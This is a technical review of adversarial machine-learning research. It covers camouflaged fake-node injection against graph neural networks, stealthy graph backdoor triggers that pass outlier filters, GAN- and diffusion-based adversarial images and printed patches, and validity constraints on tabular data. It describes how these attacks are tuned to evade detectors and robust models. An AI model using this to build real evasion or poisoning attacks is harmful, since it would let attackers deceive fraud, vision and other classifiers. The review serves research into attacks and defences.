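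Tao and colleagues' method, CANA, can be added to an existing injection attack. It is designed to make the fake nodes' ego networks follow the same distribution as those of genuine nodes, so it learns from the graph how similar neighbours usually are.

CANA's discriminator examines an ego network and estimates whether the node at its centre is genuine. It is a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a type of GNN that adds up neighbours' features instead of averaging them. A sum distinguishes a node with two identical neighbours from one with three, whereas an average does not. The attack minimises

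$$L_{\text{atk}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{div}}.$$

The attack loss $L_{\text{atk}}$ is the probability that a surrogate model gives to a target's correct class, minus the highest probability it gives to any wrong class. The camouflage loss $L_{\text{GAN}}$ is the average of $-\log D$ over the fake nodes' ego networks, so it falls as the discriminator's scores for them rise. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended this alternative generator loss, but it does little to prevent mode collapse. CANA therefore adds a diversity loss $L_{\text{div}}$, which rewards distance between the encoded ego networks of different fake nodes. This reward has no upper limit, so giving it too large a weight $\beta$ could push the fakes away from the genuine data.

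### Results against filters and robust models

Tao and colleagues targeted a fifth of the nodes in each graph and added one fake node per target. On ogbn-products, they added 2,099 fake nodes to a graph of 10,494, so one node in six was fake. Jiang and colleagues kept their fake nodes below 1%. An attacker on a real marketplace would have to register a very large number of products to match CANA's proportion of fake nodes.

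The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified on ogbn-products. Besides G-NIA, it includes TDGIA, which uses a rule of thumb to find vulnerable places for new links and then optimises the fake nodes' features. The first column of figures is the average after filtering by five outlier detectors. These averages are calculated from the individual results and differ slightly from the paper's printed averages for the two HAO rows. FLAG and GNNGuard make the GNN more robust instead of removing nodes. FLAG does this by training the GNN on deliberately altered features.

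| Attack | Outlier filters | FLAG | GNNGuard | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 25.3 | 21.1 | 19.3 | 23.8 |
| G-NIA | 22.7 | 32.9 | 32.3 | 25.5 |
| G-NIA with HAO | 27.3 | 21.1 | 21.9 | 25.7 |
| G-NIA with CANA | 56.4 | 40.1 | 34.2 | 50.9 |
| TDGIA | 43.2 | 33.4 | 39.2 | 41.2 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 27.7 | 25.6 | 33.7 | 28.3 |
| TDGIA with CANA | 47.8 | 27.5 | 30.6 | 42.4 |

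Without camouflage, G-NIA was useless against the filters. The victim model even made fewer errors than on the clean graph, perhaps because the filters discarded fake nodes in place of some genuine ones. CANA more than doubled G-NIA's misclassification rate after filtering, but the rate was still far below the 99% that G-NIA achieved with no defence.

TDGIA gained much less from CANA, and against FLAG and GNNGuard it did worse with CANA than without. Camouflage helps a fake node get past a filter, but neither of these defences filters out nodes, so camouflage may weaken the node's features with little benefit. This is not visible in the overall average because five of the seven defences are outlier filters. These filters also examined encoded ego networks, which CANA's discriminator learns to classify, so the test favoured CANA.

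On a graph of Reddit posts, HAO was better camouflage than CANA against GNNGuard. PGD alone caused a misclassification rate of 24.8%, compared with 34.8% with CANA and 52.2% with HAO, which directly targets the similarity that GNNGuard checks. CANA did much better than HAO against the outlier filters on the same graph. But HAO's advantage against GNNGuard was not consistent, because it weakened both attacks in the table.

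Tao and colleagues also varied the fidelity weight $\alpha$ for G-NIA on ogbn-products. As they raised it from 0.1 to 5, the distance between fake and genuine ego networks, according to their own measure, GraphFD, kept falling. The misclassification rate, averaged over all the defences, was highest at 0.5 and lower at 5. Since the attack loss always has a weight of 1, camouflage gets one third of the two terms' combined weight at 0.5 and five sixths at 5. As in the earlier example with a cut-off at 1.645, a middle setting does the most harm once a defence is in place.

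An attacker often cannot know whether a defence is in place. Tao and colleagues suggest trying a small number of uncamouflaged nodes first, and using camouflage only if these fail. But such a trial could alert the defender, and the attack may fail for reasons other than a defence.

Tao and colleagues removed the camouflage loss and the diversity loss one at a time from G-NIA with CANA to see which mattered more. They write that the camouflage loss is more important, but their figures imply the opposite. The misclassification rate was 50.9% for the full method, 48.9% without the camouflage loss and 33.7% without the diversity loss. If these figures are right, making fake nodes differ from one another contributed far more than the discriminator, which added only two percentage points. The two ablation figures may have been swapped. Tao and colleagues found that changing $\beta$, the weight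 on the diversity loss, from 0.001 to 1 had little effect, so it would be surprising if setting it to zero lowered the rate by 17 points. Either way, the ablation is poor evidence for the value of the discriminator.

### Optimal transport and latent codes

*JANUS* criticises earlier methods, including CANA, for considering only the area around each fake node. Fake nodes that look normal individually could still form an unusual pattern together. *JANUS* therefore constrains both the features of each fake node and the structure it creates.

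JANUS constrains the fake node's features with optimal transport. For each target, it takes a reference set of well-connected genuine nodes from the surrounding area and calculates the cost of moving the fake node's features to theirs. Standard optimal transport would spread the fake node's weight equally over the reference nodes, so the cost would be its average squared distance from them. The printed formula lets all the weight go to one reference node, so the cost is the squared distance to the nearest one. The two versions can favour different fakes. If two reference nodes have the values 0 and 4, standard optimal transport gives a fake with the value 2 a cost of 4 and a fake with the value 0 a cost of 8, while the printed formula gives them costs of 4 and 0. Neither version compares the fakes as a group with genuine nodes as a group, so the transport term alone does not stop fakes from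 being near copies of one another.

JANUS handles structure with a GIN discriminator and latent codes. Each latent code is a set of extra inputs to the generator, some categorical and others continuous. A second network predicts the code from the altered subgraph, and the generator's loss falls when the prediction is right. Different codes must therefore produce recognisably different results, which works against mode collapse. Realism depends on the discriminator, because the second network could also recognise codes in very unrealistic graphs. Both networks examine only the subgraph around a target, so a pattern spread across the whole graph could still go undetected.

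JANUS uses reinforcement learning to choose what to add. It treats the victim as a black box and is rewarded for increasing the victim's classification loss, with a bonus when the victim misclassifies the target. The generator favours links to the target's existing neighbours because these create triangles. The table shows the misclassification rate, in per cent, for an undefended two-layer GNN when each attack could add only one node with one link. G²A2C, an earlier attack, also uses reinforcement learning.

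| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | ogbn-products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.1 | 25.1 | 21.9 | 23.2 |
| G-NIA | 24.5 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 97.1 |
| TDGIA | 31.2 | 44.2 | 70.9 | 95.3 |
| G²A2C | 39.1 | 50.3 | 73.4 | 96.0 |
| JANUS | 60.7 | 66.9 | 89.5 | 98.6 |

JANUS was the strongest attack on every dataset. On Citeseer, its rate fell to 58.3% without the transport term and to 52.6% without the discriminator and latent codes. The experiment removed the last two together, so it does not show which of them mattered.

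The evidence for stealth is weaker. On ogbn-products, JANUS's fake nodes were closer to their neighbours and to the nearest genuine node than those of the other methods, but JANUS's transport term, as printed, reduces a very similar distance. Isolation forest, an outlier detector, had an AUC of 0.48 for JANUS's nodes, about the same as guessing, and 0.90 for the nodes of TDGIA with HAO. TDGIA with CANA would have been a more demanding comparison, because Tao and colleagues had already found that HAO made TDGIA's nodes easier to detect on this dataset.

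*JANUS* also tests TDGIA with both kinds of camouflage against FLAG and GNNGuard, and its results contradict those of Tao and colleagues. The table gives misclassification rates (%) on ogbn-products.

| Attack | FLAG, Tao and colleagues | FLAG, *JANUS* | GNNGuard, Tao and colleagues | GNNGuard, *JANUS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 33.4 | 75.7 | 39.2 | 80.5 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 25.6 | 87.3 | 33.7 | 90.9 |
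| TDGIA with CANA | 27.5 | 82.2 | 30.6 | 84.1 |
| JANUS | not tested | 98.1 | not tested | 93.2 |

In Tao and colleagues' experiments, both kinds of camouflage made TDGIA weaker against these defences, while in *JANUS* both made it stronger. Both studies added the same number of fake nodes, but each node had three links in Tao and colleagues' experiments and seven in *JANUS*, for totals of about 6,300 and 14,700 new links. The extra links probably explain much of the difference in overall strength. They do not obviously explain why camouflage weakened the attack in one study and strengthened it in the other, so its effect on attacks against a robust model remains uncertain.

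JANUS chooses a fake node's features before its links, a practice that more recent work questions. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* argues that this order may leave the two poorly coordinated. MonTi, Choi and colleagues' attack on fraud detectors, generates the features and links of all its fake nodes at once. It can also give some fake nodes more links than others, whereas the methods they compare it with give every fake node the same number.

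Zhao and Zhang (2025) note a simpler giveaway in *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*: many attacks give fake nodes far more features than average. They limit the number of features, and their program adds one at a time, guided by the victim model's outputs, until it reaches the limit or the target's predicted class changes. The program is also rewarded for similarity between the target and its neighbourhood, including the fake node.

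### Hidden triggers

Fake nodes can also serve as the trigger for a backdoor. A backdoor attack is a poisoning attack that leaves a model accurate on ordinary data but makes it choose a particular class whenever a trigger is present. On a graph, the attacker links a few fake nodes to some training nodes and labels those training nodes with the chosen class. The trained model associates the fake nodes with that class, so the attacker can later change any other node's classification by attaching similar fake nodes to it.

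*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the strongest existing triggers were easy to remove. On the citation graph PubMed, the GTA attack succeeded on 86.6% of its targets and UGBA on 92.3%. Both rates fell to zero after DOMINANT, the reconstruction-based detector also used to test GANI, was used to discard the 3% of nodes it reconstructed worst. UGBA already required trigger nodes to have a high cosine similarity to their targets, but it did not limit the magnitude of the trigger nodes' features.

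Zhang and colleagues argue that strong triggers tend to be outliers because models easily memorise strange patterns. A generator trained only for attack success will therefore produce strange triggers. Strength and camouflage conflict differently here than in an evasion attack. The trigger need not resemble another class or have extreme features, but the victim model must be able to learn it from a few examples, and the detector must not flag it.

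DPGBA uses a generator to create up to three trigger nodes for each target, and trains it against a discriminator. The discriminator learns only from typical genuine nodes, because if it also learned to accept the outliers in real datasets, the generator could imitate those and its triggers would still be conspicuous. To keep ordinary-looking triggers effective, DPGBA adds a loss that encourages a surrogate model to represent all nodes with triggers similarly to one another and to genuine nodes of the chosen class. It also gives more weight to targets that are harder to attack.

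Without a defence, DPGBA succeeded on 92.6% of targets on PubMed and 96.7% on Cora. After filtering, it still succeeded on 91.8% and 93.9%, and accuracy on ordinary nodes barely changed. The PubMed attack poisoned 40 nodes, so it added at most 120 trigger nodes to a training graph of nearly 16,000. The filter removed about four times that many nodes but evidently left most of the triggers in place.

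Zhang and colleagues used DOMINANT both as the test filter and to select the typical nodes for the discriminator, so the attack learned from nodes that the filter already rated as normal. They report that the triggers also passed other graph outlier detectors, which makes the result less dependent on this choice.

DPGBA weights the discriminator's loss by $\alpha$ and the loss that makes triggers easier for the victim model to learn by $\beta$. On a graph of Flickr images with no defense, raising $\alpha$ weakened the attack, while raising $\beta$ strengthened it. With the filter in place, Zhang and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ of at least 1 and a $\beta$ close to $\alpha$. Increasing camouflage alone produces triggers that pass the filter but that the victim model does not learn.

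### Backdoors without false labels

DPGBA needs control over the training labels. In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker cannot change any labels and can attach triggers only to training nodes that already belong to the chosen class. An inspector who checks the labels then finds nothing wrong. However, the trigger is harder to learn because the model can classify these nodes correctly without it.

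Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, measured the loss in attack success. With clean labels, DPGBA succeeded on only 64.2% of targets on PubMed after poisoning 100 nodes, and poisoning 300 did not raise that rate. UGBA reached about 71%. On Cora, trigger nodes made up only 34% of the three neighbours that most influenced the victim model's classification of nodes poisoned by DPGBA, so the model relied mainly on genuine neighbours.

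Their own attack, BA-Logic, poisons nodes that belong to the chosen class but are hard for a clean model to classify. These nodes contain only weak genuine evidence for the class, so the victim model is more likely to rely on the trigger. BA-Logic also trains the trigger generator to increase the trigger's influence on the victim's prediction. It outperformed the earlier attacks under the same restriction.

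Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, also select nodes that are difficult for a surrogate model to classify, and prefer those with few links. They change 5% of each selected node's features instead of adding fake nodes, so the attack requires access to existing nodes. Two penalties keep the altered node similar to its neighbours and to its original self. Poisoning 1% or 2% of the training nodes gave success rates of at least 96.7% against a standard graph convolutional network on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed.

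Xia and colleagues tested the attack against two defences that delete links between dissimilar nodes, one of which also isolates those nodes. The attack still succeeded on more than 95% of targets. They write that the defences increased its success on Cora and PubMed, but their table shows small decreases on all three datasets. Both defences check the similarity between neighbours, which the attack's penalty preserves. On PubMed, stricter limits on how far a node's features could change reduced the success rate.

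*A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) goes further and uses nodes that already occur in the training data as triggers. It attacks models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules, and leaves the structure of the poisoned graphs unchanged. Since the trigger nodes are genuine, a search for unusual nodes would find little. But a clean graph may contain the same kind of node and set off the backdoor without the attacker intending it.

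## How are realistic adversarial images generated?

Images give an attacker more freedom than citation graphs. Pixel values are continuous, so a generator can alter thousands of them slightly or produce an entirely new picture. Early GAN attacks took three forms. AdvGAN edits genuine images and keeps them realistic with a discriminator and a limit on the size of each edit. Latent search leaves an ordinary GAN unchanged and searches its possible outputs for images that fool the victim, so realism depends on the GAN's original training. AT-GAN retrains the generator to produce adversarial images and penalises it for departing from its earlier output.

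### Editing a given image

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced AdvGAN. Its generator receives a genuine image $x$ and outputs a change $G(x)$, which the attacker adds to the image. The generator minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2 - c)\big].$$

The attack loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ falls until the victim model gives its highest score to a wrong class chosen by the attacker. $L_{\text{GAN}}$ is the usual GAN objective, in which a discriminator compares the altered images with genuine images as a group. The last term compares each altered image with its original and penalises any change larger than $c$. In the tests, Xiao and colleagues also capped the change to each pixel at 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values range from 0 to 1, and at 8 of 255 brightness levels on CIFAR-10.

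Once trained, the generator can make adversarial images without using the victim model. It made 1,000 in less than a hundredth of a second, while a method that optimised each image separately took more than three hours.

On MNIST, with the same cap and no defence, the attack succeeded on 91.1% of images without the discriminator and 98.3% with it. As with Greedy-GAN, a term meant to improve realism made the attack stronger, probably by helping an imperfect search. Xiao and colleagues suggest instead that AdvGAN's high success rates may come from its images looking more like real ones, but looking real does not in itself help an image fool an undefended classifier.

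Xiao and colleagues tested realism on 100 larger colour photographs, altered to fool Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. All 100 attacks succeeded. Fifty crowd workers saw pairs of original and altered images for two seconds and picked the more realistic one. They picked the altered image in 49.4% of 500 choices, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. However, no pixel had changed by more than about 1% of its range, and people would probably overlook almost any change that small, whether or not a discriminator had shaped it. Xiao and colleagues report no human test on MNIST, where the limit on pixel changes was 30 times larger.

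AdvGAN was much weaker against adversarially trained models, which learn from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. It succeeded on 6% to 19% of MNIST images and 14% to 29% of CIFAR-10 images. It outperformed two standard attacks in every comparison except one, but the attacker had trained the generator on an undefended model and did not know about the defence.

In the experiments with black-box victims, the attack's success depended heavily on the surrogate. Xiao and colleagues first trained a surrogate to copy the victim's outputs on ordinary images. An attack built on this surrogate succeeded on only 10.3% of images against one CIFAR-10 classifier. They then alternated between training the generator and querying the victim about the generator's latest images, so that the surrogate also learned how the victim responds to adversarial images. This raised the success rate to 78.5%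 but required repeated queries to the victim. A follow-up, *AdvGAN++* (2019), generates images from latent features, a classifier's internal representation of an image, and reports higher success rates than AdvGAN.

### Searching a fixed generator

Researchers call a generator's random input $z$ a latent vector. A small change to $z$ tends to produce a meaningful difference, such as a thicker stroke, instead of scattered noise. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, used this property to search for the most similar image that changes a victim's answer. They trained a GAN on unlabelled images, and then an inverter $I$, which estimates the latent vector that would reproduce a given image. For a victim $f$ and an image $x$, the attack finds

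$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\ \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(\tilde z)) \ne f(x).$$

The basic search draws 5,000 random vectors close to $I(x)$, generates an image from each and classifies the images with the victim model. If the predicted class never changes, it searches farther from $I(x)$. The attacker needs only the victim model's predictions, so the method also works on models without gradients, such as random forests.

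Zhao and colleagues compared a random forest that was 90.5% accurate on MNIST with LeNet, an early neural network that was 98.7% accurate. Over 100 test images, the search moved an average distance of 1.24 in latent space to fool the random forest and 1.61 to fool LeNet. In a small pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, people said that 88% of the images made for the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those made for LeNet. They also judged the images made for the random forest closer to the originals 87% of the time. Fooling the more accurate classifier therefore took larger and less natural changes, even though the same generator produced every image.

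People preferred the search's images to those of a one-step gradient attack in 78% of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues note that the gradient attack's images look very different at different step sizes, so this figure is weak evidence about such attacks in general.

The search requires the victim's answer to change, but doesn't require the new answer to be wrong. In another test, the victim classified images as churches or towers. To change its answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and replaced a tree with a tower, so "tower" may well be the correct label for the altered images. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large steps in latent space can change an image's class, but in their pilot study they asked whether digits looked handwritten, not which digits they were.

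Song and colleagues did check the labels. Their generator takes a desired class $y$ as well as a latent vector. The attack starts from a random vector $z^0$ and minimises

$$A + \lambda_1 N + \lambda_2 C.$$

$A$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the victim assigns to a chosen wrong class, so it falls as the attack succeeds. $N$ averages how far each entry of $z$ has moved beyond a permitted distance from $z^0$. It keeps the search near its starting point, so different starts lead to different images. $C$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a second classifier, trained with the GAN, assigns to the intended class. On MNIST, Song and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to zero, so only the generator kept the digits in the intended class.

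They attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which guarantee for many images that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can cause an error. For each digit and each classifier, they generated 1,000 images that the classifier mislabelled. Five crowd workers then labelled each image, and an attack counted as successful if most of them chose the intended digit. The attacks succeeded 86.6% of the time against one classifier and 88.8% against the other. For attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.1, the certificates cap the success rates at 35% and 5.8%. The certificates are still valid, because they cover only images close to a known original.

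Success rates for the digit 1 were only 48% and 57%, compared with at least 81% for every other digit. About half of the images meant to be 1s therefore looked to most workers like another digit or no digit. Workers also often disagreed about images that passed the majority vote.

In a separate test, people saw a genuine image beside an adversarial one and had to identify the adversarial one. Song and colleagues compared their GAN with PGD, which they gave a pixel budget large enough to match their GAN's success rates. People identified 92.9% and 87.6% of the PGD images against the two victims, but only 76.8% and 78.2% of the GAN images. That is still far above the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the GAN images had the right label but were not good camouflage when a person could compare them with genuine images.

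In these experiments, Song and colleagues trained the GAN on all the available images, including the test set, but trained the victims only on the training set, so the attacker had more data than the defender. How well the images worked also depended heavily on the particular victim. When valid images that had fooled one adversarially trained network were given to another, the second network classified 93.7% of them correctly, compared with 99.4% of ordinary images.

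### Printed patches

A latent search can also produce a physical object. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021), Hu, Kung and colleagues searched the outputs of GANs trained on photographs for an image that, when printed and worn, stops a computer vision system from detecting the wearer. Earlier patches tended to have garish abstract patterns that attract human attention. In several surveys, people found the new patches considerably more natural than earlier ones, and their effect on detection was competitive with that of earlier patches.

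A patch also avoids the labelling problem in Zhao and colleagues' method, because the correct answer is that a person is present, whatever the patch shows. The search can turn a picture of one animal into another without invalidating the attack, as long as the result still looks like something people might wear.

### Retraining the generator

Latent search has to start again for each image. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, instead trained a generator whose outputs are adversarial from the start. They first trained an ordinary GAN that produces images of a chosen class, then made a copy of its generator and trained the copy to minimise

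$$\alpha L_a + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\|G_{\text{orig}}(z,y) + \rho - G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)\|_2\big].$$

$L_a$ falls as the victim becomes more confident in a wrong class. The second term penalizes differences between the old and new generators' images for the same latent vector and label, with a little random noise $\rho$. This training stage has no discriminator. Like AdvGAN's limit on perturbation size, the penalty measures distance from a particular original, but here the original is a generated image.

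The table shows success rates, in per cent, against victims adversarially trained on images from a multi-step gradient attack. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the victims classified by gender. The first three columns of figures are averages over several victims that the attacker knew. The last three are for one victim that the attack was not made for.

| Dataset | PGD | Song and colleagues | AT-GAN | PGD, transferred | Song and colleagues, transferred | AT-GAN, transferred |
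|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33 | 74 | 94 | 4 | 20 | 17 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 31 | 82 | 92 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| CelebA | 11 | 87 | 99 | 4 | 39 | 18 |

AT-GAN was the strongest attack on victim models it had trained against, but Song and colleagues' method transferred better to the defended models on all three datasets. AT-GAN produced 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds, while Song and colleagues' search took at least two and a half minutes. The comparison between these GAN attacks and PGD is less informative because only PGD had a fixed limit on pixel changes.

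Wang and colleagues report no human check of AT-GAN's labels. Their success rates are valid only if an image generated as a 3 still looks like a 3. In Song and colleagues' test, the same assumption failed for more than one image in ten, and retraining a generator to attack could make such failures more common. Wang and colleagues also marked some of AT-GAN's sample images as unrealistic.

They argue that the output should be realistic because, according to their theorem, the KL divergence between the two generators' distributions approaches zero as the distance between their images does. The proof wrongly assumes that nearby images imply nearby probabilities. If the old generator always outputs a pixel value of 0.50 and the new one always outputs 0.51, the distance is only 0.01 but the KL divergence is infinite, because neither ever produces the other's value. Even if the theorem were true,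 it would not show that effective attacks look realistic, because at zero distance the new generator is identical to the old one and has no additional power to attack.

The other evidence comes from two-dimensional plots of 5,000 genuine test images mixed with 5,000 adversarial ones, made with t-SNE, a method that places similar images close together. The classes stayed separate with AT-GAN's images but overlapped with those from the other attacks. This suggests that most of AT-GAN's digits resemble other digits of the same class. It does not show that they are hard to distinguish from genuine ones, since a detector could still easily separate the fakes within each class.

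*Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (Zalameda, Witherow and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2023) also applies AT-GAN to data about how people walk. It uses sequences of three skeletons, each with 13 joints, from laser recordings of nine people. On a quality scale from 1 to 9, genuine data scored 8.38, the original generator's data 4.35 and the retrained generator's data 4.10. The researchers conclude that retraining preserved quality, and the loss of 0.25 is small compared with the gap of about four points between genuine data and the original generator's data.

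However, the score is a poor test of adversarial data. It adapts the Inception score, which is high when a classifier confidently assigns samples to varied classes, whether or not those classes are right. A skeleton that makes the classifier confidently identify the wrong person can therefore score well. Zalameda and colleagues do not report how often the generated skeletons fooled the victim classifier. They generated the skeletons mainly to train a more robust classifier.

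### When a generator's images are unlike genuine ones

Latent search and AT-GAN both depend on the idea that a generator's output resembles genuine data. Zhao and colleagues' MNIST generator turns 64 random numbers into 784 pixels, so its possible images lie on a surface with at most 64 dimensions inside a 784-dimensional space. Researchers often assume that genuine images also lie close to a low-dimensional surface, or manifold. Training brings the two surfaces closer together but does not make them identical.

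One reason is that a generator is continuous, while genuine data can have gaps. Suppose genuine values lie close to −1 in one class and close to 1 in the other, with nothing in between. The generator $G(z) = \tanh(10z)$, with $z$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, imitates these data fairly well, with only 4.4% of its output between −0.5 and 0.5. But it cannot avoid the gap entirely, because a continuous function that reaches both groups must pass through every value between them. Random samples rarely fall in the gap, but an attacker who searches for values that confuse the victim will find it. The victim has seen no training data there, and there may be no correct label. Gaps within a class cause similar trouble, for example between a 1 drawn as a single stroke and a 1 with a base.

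Song and colleagues argue that most images should nevertheless keep their label. A latent vector has far fewer entries than an image, while an image has far more entries than the victim has classes. For random linear functions with independent, bounded weights, they show that having few inputs and many outputs limits how much the average output can change. A small change to the latent vector should therefore be more likely to change the victim's prediction than the image's true class. They call these assumptions relatively strong, and their own results for the digit 1 show how often the conclusion can fail.

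Staying on the surface also makes an attack less efficient. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, although they study a different attack, which uses a GAN to help reconstruct a model's private training images. When an attacker uses the victim's gradient to update a latent vector, the image can move only in directions that the generator allows, so the update discards the part of the gradient that points off the surface. Peng and colleagues measured how much of the gradient lay along the surface, using the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection onto the surface. For ordinary classifiers, this cosine was only slightly higher than for a random direction, which has a cosine of about $\sqrt{k/d}$ on a $k$-dimensional surface among $d$ pixels.

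For 64 latent numbers and 784 pixels, this cosine is about 0.29. If the victim's gradient aligned with the surface no better than a random direction does, then to a first approximation an attacker confined to the surface would have to move the image 3.5 times as far as one who could change any pixel. This helps explain why latent attacks alter the shapes of strokes and buildings, while pixel attacks can succeed with faint noise. A pixel attack keeps the image closer to its original than a latent attack does, but gives up the resemblance that comes from staying on the surface.

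In Peng and colleagues' setting, the generator trains on public images that do not include the private ones, so its surface only approximates that of the private data. An attacker who trains a GAN on public photos of faces to attack a company's face classifier would have the same mismatch.

### Attacks that see only the victim's output

More recent methods keep the generator fixed but search it in other ways. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, start with a population of latent vectors, combine and randomly alter them, and keep those whose images confuse the victim most. This requires the victim's probabilities but not its gradients. Their more successful measure of confusion is

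$$1 - |p_1 - p_2| + 1 - p_k,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the victim's two highest probabilities and $p_k$ is its probability for the intended class. The best possible score is 2, for an image that the victim splits evenly between two wrong classes.

During the search, 35% of the 1.5 million images generated for MNIST and 75% of those for CIFAR-10 fooled undefended victims. A simpler search with the same number of evaluations found about a fifth fewer adversarial images on MNIST and about a quarter fewer on CIFAR-10. The MNIST rate varied widely by digit. About 72% of the images generated as a 3 fooled the victim, but only about 1% of those generated as a 9 did.

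Nesmachnow and Toutouh write that all the generated images, which number in the millions, had high visual quality and that people could classify them correctly, but they describe no human study to support this. The claim also seems unlikely given Song and colleagues' results and because the score favours images on the border between two classes, which may be ambiguous to people too. Neither of the measures they tried penalises latent vectors unlike those the generator was trained on. Their success rates are not comparable with Song and colleagues' because they count every image produced during a search, including many similar ones, and have no independent labels.

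An attacker often receives only the victim model's final answer, without probabilities. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for this setting in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. They point out that earlier attacks searched a GAN for adversarial images, but the limited set of images a generator can produce may include none close to the original. They add that a generator can seldom reproduce a given photograph exactly, even without an attack, because it loses fine texture and sometimes changes the content.

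Their solution uses an autoencoder in place of a GAN. If $x_0$ is the original image, $z_s$ its compressed form and $z$ the altered form, the attacker submits

$$x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s).$$

Errors that occur in both reconstructions cancel out. With no alteration, $z = z_s$ and the result is exactly the original photograph, including details the autoencoder cannot reproduce. The attack then searches along the victim's decision boundary for the smallest effective alteration.

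After 5,000 queries, the adversarial images had a structural similarity to their originals above 0.99, where 1 means identical, and scored below 0.01 on a learned measure of perceptual difference. When an attack aimed for a chosen wrong class, the changes were a sixth as large as those of the best earlier methods. An autoencoder trained on ImageNet also worked for photographs of places and faces.

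This attack succeeds partly by leaving the surface of images that the autoencoder can produce. The difference between two realistic images is not itself a realistic image, and adding it to a third can move the result off that surface. Khine and colleagues argue that the differences remain meaningful because they come from the autoencoder, and that they expand the search from $k$ to as many as $2k$ dimensions. Their theorem proves only an upper limit of $2k$, so it does not guarantee any expansion. The similarity scores compare each edited image with its original. They show that the edits are small, as AdvGAN's were on ImageNet, but they do not measure whether a batch of edited images has the same distribution as genuine photographs.

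### Diffusion models and better generators

If some adversarial images look unrealistic because of flaws in the GAN, a better generator should help, and diffusion models were an obvious replacement. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) uses the victim's gradient to steer the steps from noise to image towards pictures that the victim misclassifies. *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) instead alters the partly finished image at each step, and can leave the most important regions of a reference photograph largely unchanged.

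Dai and colleagues report that their diffusion-based method had a higher success rate and better image quality than earlier unrestricted attacks on MNIST and ImageNet. They found that GAN-based attacks were especially likely to produce unrealistic images on ImageNet, where the images are far more varied than in MNIST. This is evidence that diffusion can improve strength and realism together. But the new attacks also search differently, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the generator. In the poisoning experiments on federated learning, replacing VagueGAN with the diffusion-based PCDM increased the damage only slightly and inconsistently.

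Zalameda and colleagues' scores suggest why a better generator might matter, despite the weaknesses of their measure. Retraining the generator to attack accounted for only about 6% of the quality gap between its skeletons and genuine ones, and the rest existed before the attack. In such a case, improving the generator can narrow the gap more than weakening the attack can.

Even a perfect generator would not fully remove the conflict. If its output exactly matched the genuine distribution, the attacker could select the images that the victim misclassified and submit only those. The selected images would have a KL divergence of $\log(1/e)$ from the genuine distribution, where $e$ is the victim's error rate on genuine images. This is 2.3 for the earlier example of a victim that errs on 10% of images, and 4.6 for one that errs on 1%. The attacker would also have to generate an average of 100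 images to find one that fooled the more accurate victim.

A better generator reduces the visible flaws in individual images, but a batch of images that the victim model misclassifies will still not be representative of all genuine images. As the victim becomes more accurate, the attacker must either choose from a smaller and less typical set of genuine-looking images or generate images outside the genuine distribution.

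## What if the generated data must correspond to real text, ratings or network traffic?

Any grid of permitted pixel values is an image, even if it shows nothing recognisable, but most other data lacks this property. A classifier of documents, programs or network connections usually receives a list of features that other software has computed from the object, and many plausible-looking lists correspond to no object. Generated features therefore need validity as well as strength and fidelity. Features are valid if some real sentence, rating history, program or series of packets has them.

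A fraud classifier for a shop's table of orders, with columns for goods, delivery and total, might flag every order with a total above 90. An attacker starts from an order with 80 for goods, 20 for delivery and a total of 100. The smallest change that evades the classifier lowers only the total, to 90. Each number is ordinary on its own, but the order is impossible because 80 and 20 do not add up to 90. The nearest valid order has 75 for goods and 15 for delivery, at a distance of 12.2 from the original instead of 10. If the shop sets the delivery charge, the attacker has to reduce the goods to 70, and the distance rises to 14.1. Validity does not guarantee fidelity, since an order with 5 for goods and 85 for delivery is also valid, but hardly any customer would place it.

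Generated data can resemble genuine data almost perfectly and still be invalid. A GAN trained on this table might produce an order with 75.2 for goods, 14.9 for delivery and a total of 90.3. Many outlier detectors would miss the 0.2 discrepancy, but adding the two amounts would reveal it. A generator that produces all three values without enforcing the sum will make some such error in almost every row. In this case, the attacker can avoid the error by generating the first two columns and adding them to get the third.

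### Tables

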